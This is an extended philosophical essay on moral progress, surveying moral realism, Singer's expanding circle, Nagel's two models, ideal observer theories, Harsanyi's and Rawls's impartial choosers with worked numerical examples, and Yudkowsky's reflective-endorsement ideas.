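Moore's open question argument has well-known faults. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumed what he needed to prove. If "good" does mean "pleasant", the question of whether pleasant things are good is closed, and people who think it open have misunderstood their own words. Correct definitions can also be doubted. Mathematicians took a long time to find a satisfactory definition of a continuous function, and a student who first meets it may well doubt it. The possibility of doubting a definition therefore doesn't show that it is wrong.

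A later reply to Moore's argument distinguishes the meaning of a word from the thing it refers to. Before the 1780s, a competent speaker could doubt that water was a compound of two gases, even though it was. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. Goodness might likewise be a natural property, such as well-being, even though no description of that property means the same as "good". Moore's argument would then establish only a fact about the word "good".

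Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this reply in 1991 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a different liquid and called water a single element, they would not be contradicting anyone on Earth, because they would be talking about something else. Horgan and Timmons imagine that these people also use "right" to guide conduct, as people on Earth do, but that their use of it follows strict rules about promises, while on Earth it follows the promotion of well-being. A visitor from Earth who heard them call it right to keep a disastrous promise would take them to be disagreeing about what is right, not talking about something else. So "right" does not seem to work like "water". Some naturalists, including Janice Dowell, doubt that intuitions about an imaginary language are good evidence.

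Moore's argument does leave naturalists, who identify rightness with a natural fact, needing to explain why that fact should guide anyone. Learning that a law would be right seems to settle whether one has reason to support it, but learning that it would increase well-being seems to leave that question open.

### Moral facts as natural facts

Peter Railton's article *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with what is good for an individual. A traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what Lonnie would want himself to want if he knew every relevant fact about his body and circumstances and reasoned perfectly. The better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to choose clear liquids, so clear liquids are in his interest, and this was true before he or anyone else knew it.

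Railton then applies a similar test to societies. A social arrangement is right if fully informed people who counted everyone's interests equally would rationally approve of it. The test resembles ideal observer theories, which define rightness by the responses of an imagined perfect judge, but Railton is mainly interested in the natural facts that determine what people would approve of. He offers it as a "reforming" definition, a proposal about what moral words could usefully refer to, so an ordinary speaker can doubt it without misunderstanding those words.

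Facts of this kind could cause social change. If Lonnie happens to drink clear liquids, he will feel better and may want them next time without knowing why. A society gets similar feedback when it neglects a group's interests. Members of the group resent their position and may flee, strike or rebel, and their rulers must either spend resources on repression or give way. Railton expected this pressure to push societies, unevenly and with reversals, towards norms that take more people's interests into account.

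*How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (Luco, 2019) defends a related theory, which identifies objective moral facts with natural facts about the impartial promotion of well-being among people facing a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each person does best by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. For example, families who fish the same lake each gain from a larger catch, but together they may empty the lake. Whether a catch limit would serve them all fairly depends on the lake and the families, not on what the families believe. Luco argues that such moral facts are a plausible cause of some progressive changes, including democracy, abolition and gender equality, and that this hypothesis is compatible with research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements.

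The history of slavery supports Railton's mechanism only in part. Enslaved people resisted in many societies. The revolt that began in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 ended slavery there, but Rome kept slavery for centuries after Spartacus led tens of thousands of slaves against it in the 70s BC. Whether resentment changes anything depends on weapons, allies and economic conditions as well as on how badly a society treats people. The mechanism also works poorly for those who cannot organise, such as infants and animals.

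Moral facts may seem unnecessary to the explanation anyway, since the suffering and anger of enslaved people could account for abolition without any appeal to slavery's wrongness. Naturalists have a good answer. If injustice consists in the neglect of people's interests, the neglect and the injustice are not rival causes, any more than the heat of a gas and the motion of its molecules are. But this answer works only if injustice does consist in that neglect, and Moore's question arises again here. A person may agree that a law promotes well-being impartially and still ask whether it is right, perhaps because it sacrifices someone innocent. A slaveholder may ask why impartiality should count at all. Railton and Luco treat improvement as something social scientists could investigate, but they build impartiality into their account of improvement, so the findings cannot justify impartiality.

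### Singer's expanding circle

The Australian utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning can justify impartiality. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that people evolved to care about their relatives and those who return favours. When they began to defend their conduct to the rest of the group, they had to offer reasons that others could accept, and "it benefits me" was not such a reason. People who accept that their own interests count no more than those of others in the tribe then find it hard to explain why the tribe's interests should count more than a stranger's. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may travel further than they intended. He thought the circle of moral concern had widened from family and tribe to nation and race, was beginning to include all human beings, and should include animals too.

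The principle behind the circle is equal consideration of interests, on which pains of the same intensity and length matter equally, whoever feels them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Singer holds that people can discover this truth by setting aside social norms, selfish desires and bias towards their own group. But someone can say "I put my people first, and I accept that you put yours first" without contradicting himself, because he allows everyone the same reason for partiality. Singer's argument therefore needs the further claim that group membership is irrelevant to how much an interest matters, which may be true but does not follow from consistency alone.

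Inclusion is still an attractive measure of improvement, since historians can often find out whom a code protected. Rafael Ruiz argues in *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026) that it is too coarse, because it doesn't separate how many beings count from how much they count. He calls these the width and depth of the circle. On Singer's own view, the circle is a "Moral Cylinder", in which comparable interests have the same weight throughout. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchical view that Ruiz pictures as a "Moral Cone", in which some beings, such as animals, still count, but for less. The two views may include the same beings but imply very different treatment of them.

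The distinction changes how we describe familiar cases. Few societies gave women no moral standing at all, so much of the improvement in their position consisted of giving more weight to people who already counted. Ruiz adds that people have sometimes given other beings negative weight, treating the destruction of enemy soldiers or swarms of insects as good in itself.

He also thinks that inclusion leaves out some kinds of progress. Interracial relationships and homosexuality were once treated as moral offences and should not have been, and until recently many people did not see casual sexual harassment or sweatshop labour as moral issues. Societies can also acquire better concepts, such as a fuller understanding of consent, and give less weight to honour and purity and more to harm and freedom. They can stop holding the wrong parties responsible, as European courts did when they stopped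 putting animals on trial. They can also protect whistleblowers, so that people no longer have to be heroic to act decently.

Ruiz suggests that shrinking the moral circle may also be progress, when it means giving less weight to the supposed interests of ancestors, sacred objects or nations. He cites the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who speculated in *The Narrowing Circle* that the circle's apparent expansion may be a series of shifts, in which some beings gain standing as others lose it.

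Defenders of the circle might stretch the metaphor to cover all these cases, but Ruiz replies that "expanding the circle" would then be just another name for moral progress. Singer can better defend his view by saying that equal consideration of interests is the standard and inclusion is only its most visible result. Consent, whistleblower laws and an end to pointless prohibitions all plausibly serve people's interests. Chinese mothers who bound their daughters' feet, for example, cared about them and wanted them to marry well. Ending the custom brought no new person into anyone's circle, but it spared girls years of pain. This defence keeps the principle but loses the convenient measure, because it is much harder to find out how well a society served everyone's interests than whom it recognised.

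### Nagel's two models

The American philosopher and moral realist Thomas Nagel rejects the idea that all moral progress consists of applying one timeless principle. He set out his alternative in *Moral Reality and Moral Progress*, an essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), and developed it in a short book, *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023).

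Nagel contrasts moral truths with those of chemistry. Salt was sodium chloride in 400 BC, when nobody could have understood the claim, let alone had reason to believe it. Moral truths, he thinks, concern what people have reason to do, and a reason cannot be completely hidden from the people it applies to. They may ignore it, or a religious authority may give them reasons to deny it, but they must have some way to recognise it in their own time.

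Some progress still fits the model of discovery. Nagel thinks the reasons against slavery and against suppressing homosexuality were available all along. In his view, the fact that sex can lead to procreation was never a reason to condemn desires that cannot, and anyone could in principle have seen the case for leaving people free to be happy. Attitudes changed quickly in most Western countries once gay people stopped hiding and others learned that they had gay friends, relatives and colleagues.

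On Nagel's second model, reasons come into existence through historical development. His example is a principle of free speech that T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1972 and later gave up, though Nagel still finds it plausible. Under this principle, a government may not restrict speech on the grounds that it would cause harm by giving people false beliefs or by persuading them that a harmful act is worth doing. Scanlon derived it from the idea that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Nagel argues that Sir Thomas More, Henry VIII's chancellor, could not have reached this principle because the reasons for it did not yet exist. More could have seen that his religious certainty did not justify burning heretics. But he challenged the king in the name of a higher authority, and had no experience of a state that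 claimed only secular authority over equal citizens.

If Nagel is right, the moral truth about slavery is timeless but the truth about free speech is not. A historian can call the acceptance of free speech an improvement when it occurred, but cannot say that Tudor England fell short of Scanlon's principle. People in every century should still respond correctly to the reasons available to them, but what this requires would differ from one period to the next. The second model also makes it hard to compare societies with no shared history. Nagel holds, too, that some improvements may be intelligible only to people who have already passed through earlier stages of moral thought. An admirer of the Prussian monarchy could have made the same claim about Prussia. Nagel would answer that people who have passed through the stages can still be wrong about the reasons, but outsiders would then be in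 no position to correct them.

The German political philosopher Bernd Ladwig, a realist, criticises Nagel's claim that moral truth changes. In *Die wandelbare Wahrheit der Moral*, Ladwig (2025) points out that a truth about something historical can itself be timeless. People and institutions come and go, but the truth that he holds a professorship in Berlin in 2025 does not depend on when someone states it. He also argues that the reasons for religious persecution were always bad, because no church could ever prove its doctrine. He agrees with Nagel that people may not deserve blame for failing to recognise a wrong they could not have known about, but he holds that the act was still wrong. To say that More "had" no reason to allow free speech may mean that he could not have grasped one, or that nothing counted in favour of allowing it, and the second does not follow from the first. Setiya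 (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, likewise finds it unclear what Nagel gains by saying that moral truth changes, when he could say that the truth was there and people lacked the concepts to see it.

Ladwig's version is a better standard for comparing eras because it separates judgments of a practice from judgments of its practitioners, which people often confuse. It also avoids guesses about what people in the past could have thought, which are easy to get wrong. For example, More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island whose founder let people follow their own religion, though he denied public office to those who rejected an afterlife. He did this for civil peace and because God might like varied worship, not for Scanlon's reasons. Even so, people could imagine religious toleration well before the wars of religion that supposedly made it imaginable.

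### Whether anyone can measure closeness

A standard of closeness to the truth ought to allow people to tell which of two value systems is closer. Even in science this is harder than it sounds. In the 1960s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if three conditions hold:

1. A implies every true claim that B implies.
2. B implies every false claim that A implies.
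3. A implies some true claim that B does not, or B implies some false claim that A does not.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, a theory that implies any falsehood can never be closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose A implies a false claim *f*. Then B also implies *f*, by condition 2. If A also implies a true claim *t* that B does not, then A implies "*f* and *t*". This is false, so B must imply it too, and therefore implies *t*. If B instead implies a false claim *g* that A does not, then B implies "if *f* then *g*", which logicians count as true because *f* is false. A must therefore imply it too, and since A implies *f*, it also implies *g*. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so condition 3 fails.

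Every actual moral code probably contains some error, so Popper's definition would never rank one above another. Realists can do better by comparing codes' answers to a fixed list of moral questions. One code then *dominates* another if it answers every question at least as well and at least one better. If two codes differ only over slavery, anyone who knows the right answer about slavery can easily rank them. But most pairs of codes differ on several questions, with errors on both sides, so ranking them requires deciding which questions matter most.

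Nagel replies that nobody needs to measure the distance to moral truth. He argues that a claim of progress compares two available outlooks with each other, rather than comparing each with a separate moral reality. People ask "Where should we go from here?" and weigh the reasons for changing. This fits how reformers argue, and it needs only a partial ordering of outlooks. But the weighing depends on the moral judgement of whoever does it.

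That dependence brings back the resemblance problem. A realist has to estimate where the truth lies from his own moral beliefs, so an ethnocentrist, who ranks societies by their likeness to his own, may agree with him about every society they discuss. They would differ over what would follow if their own society brought slavery back and approved of it, since only the ethnocentrist's standard would change with the society's views. They therefore mean different things by improvement, but this doesn't help an outsider tell whose verdicts are better.

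Realists can answer that chemists also judge alchemy by their own beliefs, and that the important question is whether anything could correct those beliefs. Some moral beliefs have survived tests that beliefs held only out of loyalty to one's culture would fail. The Quakers of the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting included many slaveholders in the early eighteenth century, and in 1776 the meeting resolved to disown members who would not free their slaves. Self-interest cannot easily explain a conviction that required its holders to give up so much. Sacrifice removes one common source of error, though it does not prove a belief true, since people have also made sacrifices for terrible causes. Other realists cite agreement across societies. Michael Huemer, for example, infers the truth of liberal values from the recent movement of many societies towards them.

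Nagel's account of what makes moral claims true is of little help here. Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, notes that Nagel rejects a Platonic realm of moral truths and holds that nothing makes basic moral claims true. They are, in Nagel's words, "just true in themselves". Cottingham finds this close to mere assertion. He concedes that all explanation ends somewhere. Mathematicians also accept some claims without further grounds, but they seldom disagree about which ones.

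### What past errors imply about present beliefs

Past moral mistakes are another difficulty for anyone who claims to be nearer the truth. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and intelligent people defended judicial torture for centuries. They were as confident in their moral beliefs as people are today. If so many earlier moral beliefs were false, some present ones probably are too. A separate doubt comes from evolutionary debunking arguments, on which natural selection shaped moral beliefs to help people reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true.

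Stokes (2017) thinks a theory of moral progress should meet four conditions in responding to past error. It should let people judge that progress has occurred, avoid describing progress as an ever closer match with facts outside history, leave room for revision, and not weaken the hold of moral obligations. The pragmatist Richard Rorty, who described progress without appeal to such facts, meets the first three conditions. Stokes argues that he fails the fourth because, on his account, moral beliefs lose their categorical force, the authority to bind people regardless of what they want. Stokes looks for an answer in K. E. Løgstrup, who distinguished an underlying ethical demand from the changing social norms through which people try to meet it. Realists would reject the second condition, and they find the fourth easier to satisfy because an obligation that does not depend on anyone's attitudes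 does not weaken when attitudes change.

The argument from past error also cannot support doubt about all present beliefs, because some of them must be right to show that earlier ones were wrong. Someone who gave up the belief that slavery is wrong would lose one of the best examples of a past mistake. The argument does give reason to expect that some present beliefs are false, but it does not show which ones. Nagel accepts this and recommends "a certain humility" about present convictions, since later generations may find truths that people today are too "pig-headed, dishonest, or self-deceiving" to recognise.

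Past moral mistakes also suggest where to look for present ones. Many of the worst favoured people who held power over others, and their victims' testimony carried little weight. A critic who applies that pattern to the present might start with factory farming. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people in Western societies find it hard to justify, though most of them still buy its products.

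## Improvement as what an impartial chooser would prefer

One way to guard against self-serving errors is to imagine an impartial judge and call a change an improvement if that judge would prefer the later state of affairs. Adam Smith worked out an early version in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where people judge their own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers sometimes use "moral point of view" and "impartial point of view" interchangeably.

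A realist could treat an impartial judge as reliable at detecting moral truths. Most defenders of the impartial-chooser standard hold instead that a change is better because the chooser would prefer it, so they don't need moral truths that exist apart from anyone's responses. Their standard is viewer-independent only if every suitably idealised chooser would choose the same way.

### Firth's ideal observer

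In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He chose the observer's traits by considering why people distrust some moral judges. Some judges don't know enough, so the observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. (If it also knew the ethical facts, the definition would be circular.) Others know the facts but can't imagine what it is like to be the people involved, so the observer is omnipercipient, able to picture vividly what everyone would experience. It is also disinterested, with no stake in any particular person, group or place, and dispassionate, with no love or jealousy towards particular individuals. It is consistent, always reacting to the same act in the same way, and is otherwise a normal human being. Ben-Moshe recalls in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that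 Firth thought any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God".

Under this analysis, a change in a value system is an improvement if any ideal observer would prefer the later system. An ideal observer judging foot-binding would know what the bandages did to a child's bones, could imagine the pain exactly, and would have no personal stake in the practice, such as a daughter to marry off.

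Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, doubted that all ideal observers would agree. Moral reactions depend partly on upbringing, and nothing on Firth's list removes its effects. In a possible example from his fieldwork, Hopi children sometimes caught birds and played with them until they died, and adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief among the Hopi that would explain why he reacted differently, such as that birds feel no pain, and didn't find one.

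If ideal observers disagreed, the consequences would depend on how the definition is worded. Firth wrote "any ideal observer". If one approved of an act and another disapproved, neither reaction would be shared by all ideal observers, so the act would be neither right nor wrong. Brandt suggested in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that people who call an act wrong mean that they themselves, if "normal, impartial, and fully informed", would feel obliged not to do it. Harman pointed out in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978) that two people arguing about whether abortion is wrong could then both be right, since each would only be describing his or her own idealised reactions, yet they plainly take themselves to disagree. Brandt later dropped the suggestion.

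Philosophers also dispute how often ideal observers would disagree. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, contrasts Thomas Carson's version of the theory, which allows for disagreement, with the view that there is no reason to expect any. Carson thought that a moral question has an objectively correct answer if and only if all ideal observers would have the same attitude about it. The theory would still provide a useful standard if they disagreed on some questions. Smith remarked that the politeness admired in Russia would have seemed barbarous at the French court. If ideal observers all condemned slavery but disagreed about manners, historians could call abolition an improvement without ranking Russian etiquette against French.

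A possible disagreement between ideal observers is as troubling as an actual one, so it is no defence to say that they don't exist and have never disagreed. *Ideal Disagreement* (2010) compares them with thermometers. If two real thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, but imagining a different reading is no reason to distrust a thermometer. Ideal observers have no faults for an actual disagreement to reveal.

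The Hopi example is weak evidence for such a disagreement, because neither the Hopi nor Brandt was omnipercipient, and anyone who vividly imagined what the bird felt might have stopped the game. But knowledge of pain restrains only people who already care about it, and a torturer may understand pain very well. Firth considered giving his observer love and compassion but decided against it. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes his explanation that the value of these traits to a judge seems to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

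Campbell's own observer is rational and well informed, cares impartially about the welfare of all conscious creatures, and has only the other traits that these require. It would care about the bird. It would also prefer a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller population of very happy people. Campbell accepts this result, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Jamieson denied that a society could breed its way to moral progress, but Campbell's observer could well prefer a society that tried. Adding benevolence makes ideal observers more likely to agree, but someone who ranks honour above welfare will ask why an ideal judge should care about welfare most.

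Critics also ask how ordinary people could know what an omniscient being would prefer. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that people can predict a creature's reactions without sharing its point of view, as they do with bats. They can collect facts and ask others to point out their biases. They can also look to moral exemplars such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for New York's poor. If well-informed and compassionate people approve of something, an ideal observer probably would too. This method works well where people agree on who the exemplars are, but cultures may disagree about that, and a Kwakiutl might have chosen a chief who had burned a fortune in blankets.

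### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's veil

The economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and John Harsanyi, in 1953, made their chooser impartial through ignorance. The chooser may be entirely self-interested, but has to pick a society without knowing which of its members he will be. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds four assumptions in Harsanyi's mature version:

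1. The chooser follows expected utility theory. He gives each possible outcome a utility number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.
2. He has an equal chance of becoming each of the *n* members of the society.
3. When he imagines being a particular person, he ranks that person's possible situations as that person would.
4. All choosers rank lives in the same way, even when the lives belong to different people.

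Expected utility theory rests in turn on four axioms about rational preference, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, and Mongin accepts it for the sake of argument. Since the chance of being any one person is 1/*n*, the expected utility of joining society *x* is the average utility of its members:

W(x) = (1/n) Σ u_i(x)

Here u_i(x) is the utility of person *i*'s life in society *x*. By this standard, a change is an improvement if it raises average utility.

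Suppose that in society A nine people have a utility of 60 and one has 5, while in society B all ten have 50. The average is (9 × 60 + 5)/10 = 54.5 in A and 50 in B, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers A. A chooser who judges each society by its worst-off member compares 5 with 50 and prefers B.

If the tenth person in A is a slave whose labour supports the other nine, Harsanyi's rule counts a change from A to B as a decline. His defenders can answer that real slave societies made many more people miserable. That is probably true, but it makes the case for abolition depend on how many people were miserable and how miserable they were. With nine masters at 60, the slave's utility would have to fall below −40 before the average in A dropped below 50.

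John Rawls placed his choosers behind a "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, generation, attitude to risk or idea of a good life. They also cannot tell how likely they are to end up at the bottom, and they must live all their lives with an outcome that might be intolerable. Rawls concluded that they would judge each society by its worst position. They would insist on equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. They compare what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. If the 5 and the 50 stand for amounts of those goods, they prefer B.

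Harsanyi thought this was a bad rule for making decisions. In a 1975 reply, he imagined a New Yorker with a dull job who could have a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Anyone who always avoids the worst possible outcome must stay in New York, because the plane might crash. The rule can also give odd results for whole societies. It ranks a society where everyone has 50 above one where nine people have 90 and one has 49. Rawls meant the rule only for choosing a society's basic institutions, and he doubted that, under just institutions, large gains for most people would come with small losses for the worst off.

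Mongin describes a position between the two, in which the chooser uses probabilities without assuming that ignorance means equal chances, an assumption with well-known difficulties. If the chooser gives the bad position in A a probability *p*, the expected utility of A is 60 − 55*p*, which exceeds B's 50 only if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Harsanyi's chooser sets *p* at 10 per cent and picks A, but a chooser who sets it at 25 per cent picks B. One can defend equal chances as expressing the moral idea that everyone counts equally, but Mongin objects that the argument then assumes much of what it was meant to prove.

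### How culture affects the scores

All these calculations take the scores as given. To assign them, a chooser needs a view of what makes a life go well, and people learn such views partly from their culture. Suppose that A is a society where nine men have honour. They enjoy respect, can count on the loyalty of their kin, and must avenge insults. The tenth has lost his honour, and everyone shuns him. In B nobody defers much to anybody, and all ten people choose their own work, friends and spouses. A chooser from an honour culture and one from a liberal culture could agree on all these facts and still score the lives differently:

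| | Nine honoured lives in A | One disgraced life in A | Average in A | Ten lives in B | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour-culture chooser | 60 | 5 | 54.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Liberal chooser | 45 | 30 | 43.5 | 50 | 50 |

The liberal chooser gives the honoured lives lower scores because those men may die over an insult, and thinks the outcast at least has some freedom. This reverses the ranking, although neither chooser knows their own position and both take the average. Judging by the worst-off member favours B on both sets of scores. But a chooser who thought a life without honour hardly worth living might give every life in B a 4, and then A would rank higher by that rule too.

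Vickrey's chooser does not know his future income but keeps his own tastes, so he cannot avoid this problem. The derivation works only if everyone has the same preferences about risk. In 1955 Harsanyi added that the chooser must imagine having each person's attitudes and tastes as well as their position, which means seeing the avenger's life as the avenger sees it.

This helps in comparing two possible lives of the same person, but it does not show whether the avenger's life in A is better than another person's life in B. Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, gave the example of a devout Muslim who eats pork and a devout Hindu who eats beef. Each has broken a law that matters greatly to him. To say which of them is worse off, a chooser needs some way of comparing the two violations, and neither man's preferences supply one.

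Which society the chooser prefers can depend on such comparisons. A person's utility numbers represent his preferences among gambles, and doubling or trebling all of them leaves those preferences unchanged. Suppose that, in the original example, the person with 5 in A would have 50 in B. If the chooser doubles that person's numbers, to 10 and 100, both societies average 55. If he trebles them, to 15 and 150, A averages 55.5 and B averages 60, so the chooser prefers B. The rescaling changes only how the chooser weighs that person's gains against other people's.

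Harsanyi thought that psychology could settle these comparisons in principle. People want different things because their biology, upbringing and circumstances differ, but the same psychological laws govern everyone. If *R* stands for all the causes that shaped a person's preferences, those laws determine the utility v(x, R) the person gets from a position *x*, and *v* is the same function for everybody. On this view, people share basic preferences underneath their different tastes. The honour culture and the liberal culture differ only in the values of *R* they give their members, and well-informed choosers would agree on the scores.

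Mongin accepts the psychology, which Harsanyi admitted was far-fetched, but rejects the conclusion. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich banker is worried and a poor shoemaker is carefree. Each may understand exactly how satisfied the other is, and each may want to change places. Choosers can therefore agree on how satisfied every person would be and still disagree about which person they would rather be. Without the assumption that all choosers rank lives alike, the theorem gives each chooser *i* a separate average, W_i(x) = (1/n) Σ u_ij(x), where u_ij is the utility chooser *i* assigns to person *j*'s life. The honour-culture chooser and the liberal chooser are both impartial by this test, but their averages conflict.

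Ranking societies directly by how satisfied people are would avoid relying on the chooser's preferences, but it assumes that satisfaction is what makes a life go well. People who grow up expecting little may be satisfied with little, which is one reason Sen prefers to compare capabilities. Mongin thinks anyone with an objective account of well-being would do better to argue for it directly than through an imagined observer.

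Rawls's primary goods were meant to avoid the problem, since he thought people would want them whatever else they wanted. Yet a monk has little use for a higher income, and in an honour culture a man's self-respect may depend on having more standing than others. Rawls later narrowed his aim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he came to treat disagreement between reasonable religious and philosophical doctrines as a permanent feature of modern societies. He then offered his principles to the citizens of constitutional democracies. They may be good principles for those citizens, but on this basis, using them to rank a democracy above Sparta begs the question.

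### Closed and open impartiality

Rawls's choosers also all belong to the society whose principles they choose. Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), calls this *closed impartiality*. A veil of ignorance removes the choosers' personal interests but may leave prejudices that all of them share. Athenian citizens could have been fair to one another while assuming that parents may abandon unwanted infants. A closed procedure also excludes foreigners, even if the decision will harm them. Under *open impartiality*, the judgements of people outside the group count too, and members must consider how their practices look from a distance.

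Sen took the idea from Smith, who used infanticide as his example. Smith thought the practice more pardonable among very poor peoples, who often could not feed both themselves and a child. Rachels later made a similar point about the Inuit. Smith thought that only "views of remote interest or conveniency" supported infanticide in Greece, and that custom had stopped people there from seeing how bad it was.

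Outside opinion can correct a prejudice only if outsiders do not share it. In Aristotle's time, the Athenians' neighbours also kept slaves, so foreign opinion would have reassured the Athenians about slavery. For Sen, a foreign judgement matters because of the reasons behind it, not the number of people who hold it. He is content for discussion to leave some alternatives unranked. His open procedure is a good way of finding errors, but it does not define improvement, because people still have to judge which reasons are good.

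Ben-Moshe turns Smith's spectator into something closer to a definition. A *societal* impartial spectator applies a society's own rules fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A *universal* one considers the interests and perspectives of everyone whom an act affects, and so can condemn the rules themselves. Slaveholders expect impartiality in disputes among themselves, but they exclude slaves from the "people" who count. Ben-Moshe thinks they could correct this in stages, by learning more about the people they exclude, then imagining themselves in those people's situation, and finally imagining what it is like to *be* them.

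His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton wrote that African women had the same finer feelings as Europeans. He recalled sleeping safely in African towns with only a mat for a door, and described captives who had never seen the sea and feared that their buyers meant to eat them. But Newton had given up the sea in 1754, after an illness, and did not publish the essay until 34 years later, so knowing and pitying Africans did not quickly make him an abolitionist. Similarly, Cicero was fond enough of his slave Tiro to free him but continued to own others.

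Ben-Moshe concedes that his account starts from a commitment to impartiality. Taliaferro reports the objection that any ideal observer theory is circular because impartiality is already a moral ideal. Ben-Moshe replies that the commitment is modest, because even slaveholders and Nazis accept it among themselves, and extending it to everyone is a gradual achievement. But, as with Singer's expanding circle, consistency alone does not require that extension. Philip Kitcher, an ethicist who replaces the single judge with an ideal conversation, includes everyone affected from the start.

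### What people would endorse on reflection

Another approach idealises the judge's thinking instead of the judge's position. It counts a change as an improvement if people would endorse it after learning more and thinking longer. The American writer Holden Karnofsky defends a version of this in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, where he calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He does not think morality is objective, but he cares what a future self who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices.

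Some of Karnofsky's readers raised the resemblance problem. He answered that he counts as progress only those future changes that the reader would consider progress, because they come from better knowledge and reasoning or "for any other good reason". This explains why the passage of time alone does not make a change progress, but it makes what counts as progress depend on the reader.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* shows how difficult it is to recommend an improvement without repeating the values of one's own culture. The chronophone is a telephone to Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, that transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of the caller's words. If a caller recommends votes for women because modern culture approves of them, Archimedes hears a recommendation of something his own culture approves of, such as rule by a virtuous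 tyrant like Hiero II of Syracuse. A careful argument for equality before the law comes out as an argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, because the caller knew the conclusion in advance. Only genuine doubt gets through, so a caller who has seriously wondered whether the scientific method is right might lead Archimedes to wonder about deference to authority.

Yudkowsky reasons that the first people to turn against slavery cannot have been looking for arguments against it, since anyone looking for such arguments has already turned against slavery. Useful advice must therefore be a method that could lead people in any period beyond the values they began with. Genuine doubt meets that condition but doesn't guarantee improvement. Many Europeans in the 1920s and 1930s sincerely doubted democracy, with terrible results.

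In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky describes his present values as an approximation to the morality he would hold if he heard all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". He had already applied the idea to humanity as a whole in a 2004 essay, which used the term *coherent extrapolated volition* for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He proposed it as a goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence, so that its makers would not impose the values of their own time forever. The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

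People from different cultures might agree on very little after reflection, because the result may depend on where they start. Yudkowsky includes in a person's morality the kinds of argument that would persuade that person, and people with different values may find different arguments persuasive. Someone from an honour culture who thinks hard about feuds may decide that they need better rules. Irish gentlemen drew up a detailed code for duels in 1777, apparently for a similar reason.

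Thomas Jefferson and John C. Calhoun were educated slaveholders who thought about slavery for decades. Jefferson called it a great wrong, though he freed very few of his own slaves, and Calhoun called it "a positive good". Neither had heard every argument or fully imagined a slave's life, so their disagreement does not prove that people would still disagree after ideal reflection. If Jefferson and Calhoun still would, abolition was an improvement by the standard of what Jefferson would endorse on reflection and a decline by Calhoun's.

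## Improvement as better access to basic human goods

Some philosophers count a change as an improvement if it gives people better access to the basic goods of a human life, such as health, knowledge and companionship. They think shared facts about human life can support this standard without an idealised judge. For example, Calhoun and the people he enslaved disagreed deeply about slavery, but all of them had to eat, felt pain and knew that they would die.

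### Rival answers to shared questions

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, found a basis for such a standard in Aristotle. Relativists point out that societies admire different virtues, and that the "great-souled" man on Aristotle's own list sounds very like a Greek gentleman. Nussbaum replies that Aristotle did not just record what his neighbours admired, since several of the virtues he described had no name in Greek and he had to make names up. He started from areas of life in which everybody has to act somehow, such as facing death, managing bodily appetites, dividing scarce resources and responding to insults.

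Each virtue then gets two definitions. The thin definition of courage is whatever it takes to act well in the face of death and other serious harm. The thick definition specifies what acting well consists of, and societies disagree about it. Nussbaum compares courage to thunder. People who attributed thunder to Zeus and people who explain it by physics have different theories about the same noise. Likewise, Greek pride and Christian humility are rival answers to the question of how people should regard their own worth. Nobody can avoid the question, because even a person who never thinks about it behaves in one way or another. Such shared questions also help explain why the visitor to Moral Twin Earth hears a disagreement about what is right, since the people of both planets have to decide what to do about promises that turn out badly.

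Progress in ethics, on this account, means finding a better thick definition. Aristotle thought the Greeks had made some progress. They no longer bought their wives or walked about armed, and he ridiculed a law in the city of Cyme that required a court to convict a man of murder if his accuser produced enough witnesses from the accuser's own family. Aristotle also defended slavery, so the method does not protect those who use it from the prejudices of their time.

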